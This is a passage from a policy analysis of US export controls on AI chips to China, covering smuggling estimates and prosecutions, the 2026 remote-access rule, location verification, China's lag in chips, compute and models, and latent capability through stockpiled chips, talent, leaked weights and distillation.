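Earlier estimates were lower but overlap with Epoch's. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024 alone. CNAS researchers had found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers' claimed stocks implied about 100,000 H100s, although CNAS (2025) called these data patchy and probably unreliable.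 According to Epoch, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch used part of the CNAS method.

Customs records provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion gap would pay for roughly 100,000 chips at about $31,000 each, the average price in the largest alleged smuggling case. Countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, so the gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it.

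### Prosecutions and the Megaspeed inquiry

Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged diversion that Epoch counted. In the larger one, the US Justice Department charged several people who worked for Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors allege that they diverted $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips through a front company that was sending them on to China. According to the indictment, $510 million worth arrived there in April and May 2025, and the front company had no capacity to store or use most of what it ordered. Exporters of nuclear dual-use goods have long had to look for this kind of mismatch. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had put shipments to the company on hold long before prosecutors made the allegations public.

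The other cases are much smaller. One plea agreement covers 1,776 H100s that apparently reached China, and the smallest case on Epoch's list involves a college student with six chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026 as part of much larger contracts. Purchases that small are hard to find but add little computing power.

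Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is the second large case. According to press reports that Epoch quotes, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued servers equivalent to only about 86,000 processors at its sites. Nobody has publicly accounted for the other 50,000. Under Epoch's model, anywhere from none to all of them could have gone to China. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Megaspeed denies breaking the export rules and that US authorities are investigating it.

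Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and wanted to "get to the bottom of this", according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). Two days earlier, in a closed House session, he accepted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. He maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

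The news aggregator Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Admits Chip Smuggling Amid Senate Security Grilling* (2026) reports that Nvidia became suspicious when Megaspeed refused to let Nvidia staff inspect boxed servers, and that it suspended the relationship in 2025. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records Senator Elizabeth Warren's unproven allegation that the Commerce Department had cleared Nvidia's exports and reportedly muzzled officials investigating Megaspeed.

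### Renting the chips instead

Epoch's estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies use without importing them. A Malaysian company can legally buy Nvidia servers, install them where it said it would, and rent them to a developer in China. The developer sends its data and code over the internet and downloads the trained model. Utilities do something similar when they pay a foreign plant to enrich their uranium, but someone then has to ship the uranium across a border, where safeguards apply.

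American rules long treated renting out computing capacity as lawful. The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 BIS opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing such capacity is not an export. In October 2023 BIS barred shipments of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not specify whether that included renting. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became top-ten importers of AI chips, as data centres there served Chinese customers.

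In May 2026 BIS confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also needed licences to receive advanced chips, wherever they operated (Crowell & Moring, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered*, 2026). The guidance stopped a Chinese company's Singapore branch from buying the chips without a licence, but did not settle whether the branch could rent them from someone else.

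### The rule of November 2026

BIS released an interim final rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that, under the rule's main test, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides or will provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance, the rule's measure of chip power) to a restricted company. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

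An H100 has a TPP of 15,832 (1,979 × 8), so the limit works out at

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

Press reports round the limit to 750 H100s. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million TPP (total processing performance) with roughly 50,000 H100s, or 15,800 each, which gives almost the same limit. At eight chips to a server, the limit is about 95 servers. About 300 newer chips, each with two and a half times the processing power, would also reach it.

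The limit applies to one data centre, or to several that share computing resources or workloads. Capacity in unconnected data centres appears to count separately, so a company could in principle rent a little less than the limit in each of several places. It would struggle to train one large model that way, but it could run many copies of a trained model.

The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre later starts renting restricted amounts of computing power to a Chinese company, its operator needs permission. The United States claimed a similar right when it insisted on a veto over reprocessing spent fuel in South Korea. That veto was easier to enforce, because spent fuel is harder to hide than a change of customer on a server.

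The rule therefore relies on due diligence. Exporters must obtain records of how a data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. National Law Review says that if the operator won't supply enough information, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives a stricter interpretation, under which an exporter in that position is presumed to know of a forbidden use.

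| Situation | Treatment under the rule |
|---|---|
| Data centres already serving restricted companies above the limit | Must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027 |
| Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Need a licence, which BIS considers case by case |
| Buyers in those five countries with a US headquarters or parent | Exempt if the required monthly reports reach BIS |
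| Computing used only for commercial recommender systems | Exempt after a filing with BIS |
| Shipments already on their way | May finish under the old rules within 30 days |

Online shops and social media companies use recommender systems to suggest products or content to users. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says the exemption covers systems that work from data such as past purchases, searches and demographics. The hardware can also train other models, so someone has to check that the customer uses it only for recommendations. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a further licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved entities.

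The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. BIS now says its 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals. A data-centre company could fairly ask why BIS had wanted a new law if the 2023 rule was enough.

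Much of the United States' leverage over foreign data centre operators comes from its control over future chip supply. According to The Vanguard USA, data centres that serve restricted companies without getting a licence in time face future export restrictions. This is a serious threat to a cloud company because its chips become outdated within a few years. It would matter less to a front company that planned to close after a few large orders.

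### How chip checks compare with nuclear ones

Counting chips sounds hopeless beside counting fissile material. Megaspeed alone imported about 17,000 servers' worth of processors, while the Commerce Department made only 428 post-shipment checks on all kinds of dual-use goods in the three years that GAO audited in 2004. But an inspector doesn't have to see every server. If a share f of the servers is missing and the inspector asks to see n of them, chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is

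1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Random checks of a small number of servers can expose large diversions, though they easily miss small ones. If 50,000 of 136,000 processors were missing, or about 37%, an inspector who asked to see ten randomly chosen servers would find at least one missing about 99% of the time. If only 1% were missing, checking ten servers would give a 10% chance of finding a missing one, and the inspector would need to check about 300 for a 95% chance.

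This calculation assumes that the inspector has a reliable delivery list, chooses the servers, and can recognise each one. In written testimony to a House committee, Gregory Allen, who founded the analysis firm Decision Tree Research, cited reporting that smugglers with advance warning had disguised other servers as the ones they had sent to China. GAO found a similar weakness in 2004. Officials had rated 62 checks favourable without seeing the goods. More inspectors would help only if they could arrive at short notice and verify what they were looking at.

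An inspector also needs permission to enter. The IAEA has a legal right of access in states with safeguards agreements, but no international body has a similar right to inspect chips. American agents need permission from the company and often from the host government. Malaysia and Singapore have more reason to cooperate than Iraq had in 1989, since they want to keep buying American chips. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Officials could compare those figures with exporters' records, much as nuclear inspectors compare accounts with measurements. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so the authorities there have no reason to help.

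An inspector who counts every chip correctly still can't tell who is using them remotely. That would require rental contracts, ownership records and some evidence of who used the machines. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without a customer-identification scheme, the government can't know how China is using this computing power or how buyers get around the rules.

Sellers have mixed incentives, as they did when American companies exported machine tools to Iraq. Nvidia sells processors to server makers, which sell to data centres, so each company can say it dealt with a legitimate customer. Smuggled chips can fetch one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price in China. Epoch quotes a report about a broker whose $120 million order was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia staff, but the inspectors wanted to check that the expensive equipment was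 properly installed.

In NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026), Allen says Nvidia's export-control executives admitted in 2025 that they had not read news reports on how smugglers could defeat their safeguards. Huang says the company has since appointed a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence. American law gives sellers some reason to look harder because it counts deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge, though prosecutors still have to prove that the avoidance was deliberate.

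### Location verification and the Chip Security Act

An AI chip, unlike a centrifuge, can be used to help verify its own location. In the usual proposal, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip returns it signed with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures the delay. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 km and the chip is at most 1,500 km away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away.

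A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't speed it up, so the chip can appear farther away than it is but not nearer, unless someone extracts its key. The method is better at confirming that a chip is in the right region than at finding a stolen one. A slow network may also make an honest customer look suspicious, and chips in a data centre with no outside connection can't reply at all. Inspectors would still have to visit those sites, but they could skip many others.

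The Chip Security Act, which was not yet law in early December 2026, would require location tracking for advanced processors. The Business Times noted that Republican leaders had an incentive to put their own terms into the annual defence bill before Democrats took control of Congress in January. Nvidia already has a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says helps to detect and prevent smuggling. A legal requirement would matter most for customers who would otherwise decline to be tracked.

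The direct costs would include running trusted servers near the main data-centre regions, protecting the keys and investigating false alarms. If chips already have suitable security hardware, manufacturers could avoid much of the cost of redesigning them. Chips that have already been smuggled would be harder to cover, because their owners have no reason to install an update.

Security is a more serious objection than cost. A system that can query every advanced chip would attract hackers, and foreign customers may fear that a later version could switch their chips off. Both risks depend on the design, since a chip can answer a timing test without revealing its workload or accepting commands. Customers would still need a way to verify that their chips work this way. Huang argues more broadly that excluding Nvidia from China gives its Chinese competitor Huawei a protected home market. That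 is an objection to limits on sales, and it applies less to tracking the chips that Nvidia sells elsewhere.

Location checks could cut the time it takes to discover a diversion from years to days, so an exporter could stop the next shipment. They would not stop a Chinese company from remotely using chips it rents in Malaysia, because those chips would still be at their declared location.

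## How much time have chip and lithography controls bought?

Smuggling and foreign data centres have weakened the American controls, but the controls may still have delayed China in making advanced chips, accumulating computing power and building good AI models. A long delay in chips need not mean a long delay in models, because developers can link more weak chips together or find ways to train a model with less computing power.

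It is easier to measure how far China is behind than how much of the gap the controls caused. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, said America was "a couple years ahead of China" and would not let it catch up, as Allen and Goldston record in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (2025). China was already behind when the controls began, so they account for only the part of today's gap that would have closed without them.

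The controls also began to constrain China later than their start dates suggest. Nvidia could still sell China the A800 and H800, which were nearly as capable as the banned chips, until October 2023, and Chinese companies could buy foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) until the end of 2024.

### Chips and lithography machines

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, increasingly relies on the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to produce them. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's most powerful chip of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. That is half the speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, so Epoch puts Huawei about four years behind. Epoch doesn't expect Huawei to come close to the B200, an Nvidia chip from late 2024, until the Ascend 970 arrives in late 2028.

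Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* rates Huawei's hardware more favorably, placing a sister chip, the 950PR, between the H100 and the newer H200. The higher ranking probably comes from counting operations on 4-bit numbers, which the H100 does not support natively. Total processing performance (TPP), the measure in the American rules, corrects for this by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The 950PR scores about 8,000 (2,000 × 4), against 15,832 for the H100.

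SMIC's most advanced process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre. The process that TSMC uses for Nvidia's next chips fits about 224 million. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to rely on repeated DUV exposures, and its next process should increase density by only about 20%. Huawei is trying to compensate by putting more silicon in each package and connecting thousands of chips into one system. It also plans to stack layers of logic, but not in an Ascend chip until 2030.

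China is working on its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Epoch expects China to have advanced lithography sometime after 2030. Making reliable machines in quantity would take much longer than making a first working chip. ASML needed nearly two decades to get from a prototype to commercial production.

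The controls have the clearest effect on lithography. A Chinese buyer had an EUV machine on order in 2019 when the Dutch government stopped the sale, so China has gone seven years without a tool it was about to receive. Its chips have been delayed by less than seven years, because DUV machines can do part of the same work and SMIC would have needed time to master EUV.

Huawei's own purchases also suggest that the controls held it back. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through a shell company in 2024. It evidently preferred foreign parts when it could get them, and without controls it could have kept ordering better ones.

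### Memory as the bottleneck

In 2026, a memory shortage limits Huawei's output more than processor quality does. Epoch estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips this year, using memory from four sources.

| Chip | Memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
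| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

About a third of the chips therefore depend on foreign HBM. Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million HBM stacks before the controls took effect, and Epoch expects this stock to run out in 2026, so the memory control may only now be starting to have its full effect.

Together the 1.5 million chips have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese factories, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

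These forecasts depend on how fast CXMT, China's largest memory maker, expands. Epoch assumes the capacity CXMT devotes to HBM will grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. In a very optimistic case for the whole Chinese memory industry, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be at most 18% of Epoch's estimate of Nvidia's production in 2028.

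### China's share of computing power

Estimates of China's computing power differ mainly in what they include. ChinaTalk added up every source it could identify and compared the total with Epoch's estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide.

| Chips counted | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese-made chips | 1.36 million | 7% |
| Also counting smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9% |
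| Also counting chips rented abroad | 2.84 million | 14% |

The last total has a wide 90% range, from 1.8 to 4.8 million, mostly because nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies rent. ChinaTalk doubts that they can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That seems too pessimistic, since a training run takes place inside the data centre, wherever its owner is. A ChinaTalk colleague separately estimated the total from the work that Chinese AI companies need to do and also got 2.8 million, but conceded that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

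Other estimates of China's share of AI computing power range from just over 5% to 15%, and they also differ in what they include. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Chinese customers' share of the world total at just over 5% at the end of 2025, and that share had been falling. This figure leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from the smaller Chinese designers. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated from customs and production data that about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in China and 72% in the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put China's share at 15% and the United States' at about 75%, counting only the large systems in its dataset.

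A share can be converted into time if both countries' stocks grow at about the same rate. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The United States has about 7.2 times as much as China on the October figures, so China is behind by

ln(7.2) / ln(2.5) ≈ 2.2 years

If China's share were 14%, the lag would be about 1.8 years. China therefore has roughly the computing power that the United States had two years ago, but the controls are not the only cause, because American companies also have much more money to spend on chips. Private AI investment in the United States reached $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, although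 a shortage of chips may be one reason.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, comes closest to estimating what would happen without them. It calculates that exporting three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same processing power as an H100, so this would also exceed ChinaTalk's estimate of all the computing power China now has, including rented chips. By this estimate, refusing the sale denies China the equivalent of two or three years of its own production. That holds only if China would buy all three million, and in 2026 the Chinese government kept most H200s out.

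Individual sites also show the gap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, about 7% as much as the largest American site. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 in early 2028, an increase of about 74% in more than a year, while new capacity worldwide doubles every nine months.

### Models are only months behind

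Chinese AI models have lagged behind American ones by much less than Chinese chips have. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2023, Chinese models have reached a given score seven months after American ones on average, with a range of four to 14 months. An American model has led the index throughout that time.

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January. The average gap was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI gives as the usual pace of the leading models. The two estimates differ partly because new models arrive in jumps, so the four-month figure is approximate. The UK AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that two leading Chinese open models were four to seven months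 behind, but it tested them only on cyber tasks.

Some evidence suggests a smaller gap. Caixin Global reports that Stanford's AI Index for 2026 put the difference between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, though a percentage on a test can't be converted directly into months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, initially ranked third on one independent index. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests Moonshot chose.

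Neither Epoch's figure of four months nor the British institute's figure of four to seven months measures the effect of export controls. Epoch compared open models with closed ones, but some open models are American, and some Chinese companies keep their best models closed. The institute compared American and Chinese models, but developers in the two countries also differ in money, staff, data and what they choose to work on. Both organisations could test only models they had access to, which may exclude the strongest ones that companies use internally.

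The models also reflect chips bought before the rules tightened. Allen and Goldston note that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reportedly trained a leading May 2024 model on Nvidia A100s stockpiled before October 2022. It trained its better-known R1 on H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. R1 is therefore weak evidence of what a Chinese company could do under the current controls.

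More efficient training has made up for some of the missing chips. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch's index, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5, released the previous August. Epoch's figures imply that Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh as much computing to train, although the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) treats such gains as evidence that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint. They are at least evidence that a follower can catch up with much less computing. But American companies can use the same methods on far more chips, and reaching a new level first may take much more computing than matching it later.

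Chip shortages have slowed at least one Chinese model. According to Epoch's report on Huawei, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and returned to Nvidia chips. It used Ascend chips for some of the training of a later model, V4. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* points out that Huawei did not specify which stage of training, and the first stage is by far the most expensive. Nobody appears to have estimated how good Chinese models would be now without the controls.

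### Did the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Critics argue that the controls pushed China to build its own chip industry. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* observes that Chinese chip development has accelerated as the controls have tightened, and that scarcity has encouraged more efficient models. This correlation doesn't establish that the controls caused the acceleration, because the worldwide AI boom began at almost the same time as the October 2022 controls.

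China's effort is older than those controls. The government set up its main chip investment fund in 2014 and launched a second round in 2019. Huawei released its software for Ascend chips in 2018. American policy may still have contributed, because the United States put Huawei on its trade blacklist in May 2019 and pressed the Dutch to block the EUV sale that year. But China had decided to build a chip industry before either step, much as India had planned to reprocess fuel before its suppliers withdrew.

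The effort grew after 2022. A third round of the state fund raised 344 billion yuan in 2024, about as much as the first two combined. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* says that Huawei has bought more than $9 billion of chipmaking tools, both to use and to reverse engineer, and has created its own toolmaker, SiCarrier. Huawei would have had less reason to copy foreign tools if it could have bought them freely.

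Customers have also switched to Chinese suppliers. When the United States stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025, Huawei became the largest source of AI computing power in China. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that Chinese firms will supply 86% of the country's AI chips by 2030.

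Revenue and market share show how strong demand is for Chinese chips, and the controls have almost certainly raised that demand. These figures don't show that Chinese factories can meet it, because a company can have 86% of a market that is badly short of chips. In 2025 a Huawei executive claimed that Chinese firms had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, but a year later Huawei was still producing less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* forecasts that China will become independent in AI processors in 2027 or 2028. Epoch thinks Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. These forecasts are partly compatible, since a country can stop depending on imports and still have worse chips and fewer of them.

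The H200 sales of 2026 were a rough test of the opposite policy. If American refusals drove China to develop its own chips, renewed sales should have weakened that effort. Chinese companies did order H200s, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that developers there will keep preferring Western chips for training. But the Chinese government held back imports to protect demand for domestic processors, and Huawei based its 2026 forecast on existing orders. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would have equalled about two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year.

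Critics can reply that the controls have made China's government distrust American supply, and that lifting them can't restore its confidence. That is plausible, and if it is right, selling more chips would do little to undo the damage. Controls on chipmaking machines and memory limit how much China's industry can produce, however badly it wants to replace Nvidia, so the backfire argument is much weaker against them than against controls on finished chips.

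### Months in AI, years in nuclear weapons

The estimates for AI have the same weakness as those for nuclear programmes, where the delay could have been anything from zero to ten years for Pakistan and zero to 21 years for North Korea. The observed gap between China and the United States is usually the upper limit on the delay, assuming that China would have caught up without controls but not moved ahead.

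| | China's gap in 2026 | Part due to controls | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making AI chips | About 4 years | Probably a large part | Moderate that there is a delay, low on its size |
| Total computing power | About 2 years | Some, since China also has less money to spend | Low |
| Quality of models | About 4 to 7 months | Anywhere from none to all | Very low |

The delay to chips is comparable with some of the nuclear delays. But AI models are closer than chips to what the controls are meant to hold back, as bombs are in the nuclear case, and the possible delay to models is only months.

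AI also advances much faster than nuclear weapons technology. A state that builds its first bomb ten years late gets much the same weapon it would have had earlier, whereas an AI developer that is seven months late matches a model its rivals have already replaced. A steady gap in AI can therefore be useful while it lasts, but to preserve it the supplier has to keep improving and keep the controls working.

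A delay of several years in a nuclear programme could outlast the government that wanted the bomb. Argentina and Brazil both changed from military to civilian rule while their enrichment programmes were still struggling. A delay of seven months rarely leaves time for a change of government or a treaty.

A lead of a few months could still matter if someone has a definite use for it. If a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, its developer could give it first to the companies that maintain the software, so they could fix the worst flaws before a comparable open model appears. A short lead would also matter more if AI systems greatly sped up AI research, because the leader might pull further ahead in that time. It would matter little if nobody used the time to prepare, or if a weaker model was good enough for the rival. A seven-month delay in getting a model would also make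 little difference to an army that takes three years to adopt a new system.

The shortage of chips can also matter after a country's models have caught up. Each running copy of a model needs computing power, so a country with a seventh of the chips can run roughly a seventh as many copies of an equally good model. That limits how many people, companies or military units can use the model at once, an effect of the controls that comparing test scores would miss.

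## What would latent capability mean for AI?

A country with weaker AI models than its rivals may still be able to catch up quickly once it decides to. Latent capability in AI would be the means to build or run a dangerous system soon after deciding to do so or leaving an agreement that forbids it. Training a large new model takes weeks or months, but a developer that has already trained and stored a dangerous model could start running it within hours.

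Training a model requires chips and people who know how to use them, and running one requires chips and the model's weights. An estimate of latent capability therefore has to cover chips, skilled people and weights.

### Chips that are already installed

Chipmakers had sold 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and about 12 to 16 million of them were probably running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The five best-supplied AI developers probably used less than half of those running. Smaller developers, open-weight models and systems for video, biology and online recommendations probably used much of the rest. In an emergency, a government could order the owners to use those chips for other work.

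Most of the owners are companies. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Some leading developers own few of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million, nearly all of them rented. Rented chips give a developer latent capability only until the owner, or the owner's government, cuts off access. The same is true of Chinese companies that rent chips in Malaysia.

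Chips also wear out, though estimates of how fast vary. David Bader, a data scientist quoted in *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025), says that about 9% of AI processors fail each year. At that rate, 62% of a stockpile would still work after five years. He thinks a chip can be used to train models for only 18 to 24 months, and to run them for another five years. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a working chip loses its value once its electricity and cooling cost more than its output earns. Some chips last longer. Goedecke notes that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the business had never retired a server containing A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020.

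A government that kept chips for an emergency would care more about whether they failed than whether they were profitable. Its old chips would also stay competitive if an international agreement stopped everyone from buying newer ones.

### Talent and unwritten knowledge

Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier AI research, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of AI much smarter than people.

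Pay draws many of these researchers to the United States. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. But researchers can leave much faster than a country can build a chip factory. Some have moved from leading laboratories to smaller ones, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral.

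Ideas spread without anyone changing jobs. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, several competitors released their own within months, some trained with several times less computing power.

Some of the skill is harder to copy. A published paper usually describes what worked, with less detail on the many failed attempts or how the team knew which problems to fix first. Epoch found that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so they evidently can't just copy other companies' methods. DeepSeek's failure to train its R2 model on Huawei chips also suggests that practical experience matters. Lack of that experience could delay a nuclear programme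 by years. The AI examples suggest delays of months, but those organisations were already skilled.

### Published, leaked and stolen weights

A model's weights are a computer file, and every copy works as well as the original. A developer that regrets publishing its weights can take down the download page or change the licence. But it has no complete list of who holds copies and can't delete files on other people's computers.

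Leaks have the same result. In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public file-sharing network. Theft of weights may be harder to notice than theft of plutonium, because the owner still has the weights afterwards. Stolen plutonium leaves the operator with less than its records show.

Whoever has the weights still needs hardware to run them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 13 of them, or in practice two servers with eight chips each. Storing each parameter in half a byte would let the model fit on one server, with some loss of quality. A university or a criminal group could buy or rent that much hardware. Running thousands of copies at once would take far more chips.

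### Copying a model from its outputs

A developer can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, by sending the model many questions and training its own model on the answers. Engineers loosely call this distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing it with its Claude models. Epoch AI says MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens, or word fragments, this way. About 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of the ability of DeepSeek's R1 model to smaller models.

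Small copies lose some of that ability. On a difficult mathematics test, R1 scored 79.8%, a copy with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. The 32-billion-parameter copy would fit on a single H100.

Epoch tentatively estimates that distillation can cut the computing needed for a broadly capable model several-fold, which is probably too little to make up for having a tenth of a rival's computing power. The copier still has to do some training by trial and error. Developers can make distillation harder by offering their best models only to selected customers, but they would lose sales.

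### A breakout calculation

As of September 2025, the largest training run for which Epoch AI had published an estimate was that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Suppose that a state has promised not to train anything so large and then decides to do it. An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, or roughly 40% of its theoretical maximum for 16-bit numbers. The time needed is

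time = total operations / (number of chips × useful operations per second)

With 100,000 chips this comes to 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days.

| H100s | Training time | Comparable stock |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 145 days | Slightly more than Huawei's Horinger data centre |
| 290,000 | 50 days | xAI's Colossus 1 data centre; the low end of Epoch's range for chips smuggled into China |
| 1.6 million | 9 days | Everything Google DeepMind used at the end of 2025; the high end of the smuggling range |

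The calculation's least realistic assumption is that all the chips are in one cluster. Chips constantly exchange results during training, and slow connections leave them idle. Smuggled chips are probably scattered among many owners, so a government would have to find, move and connect them before it could use them for a single training run.

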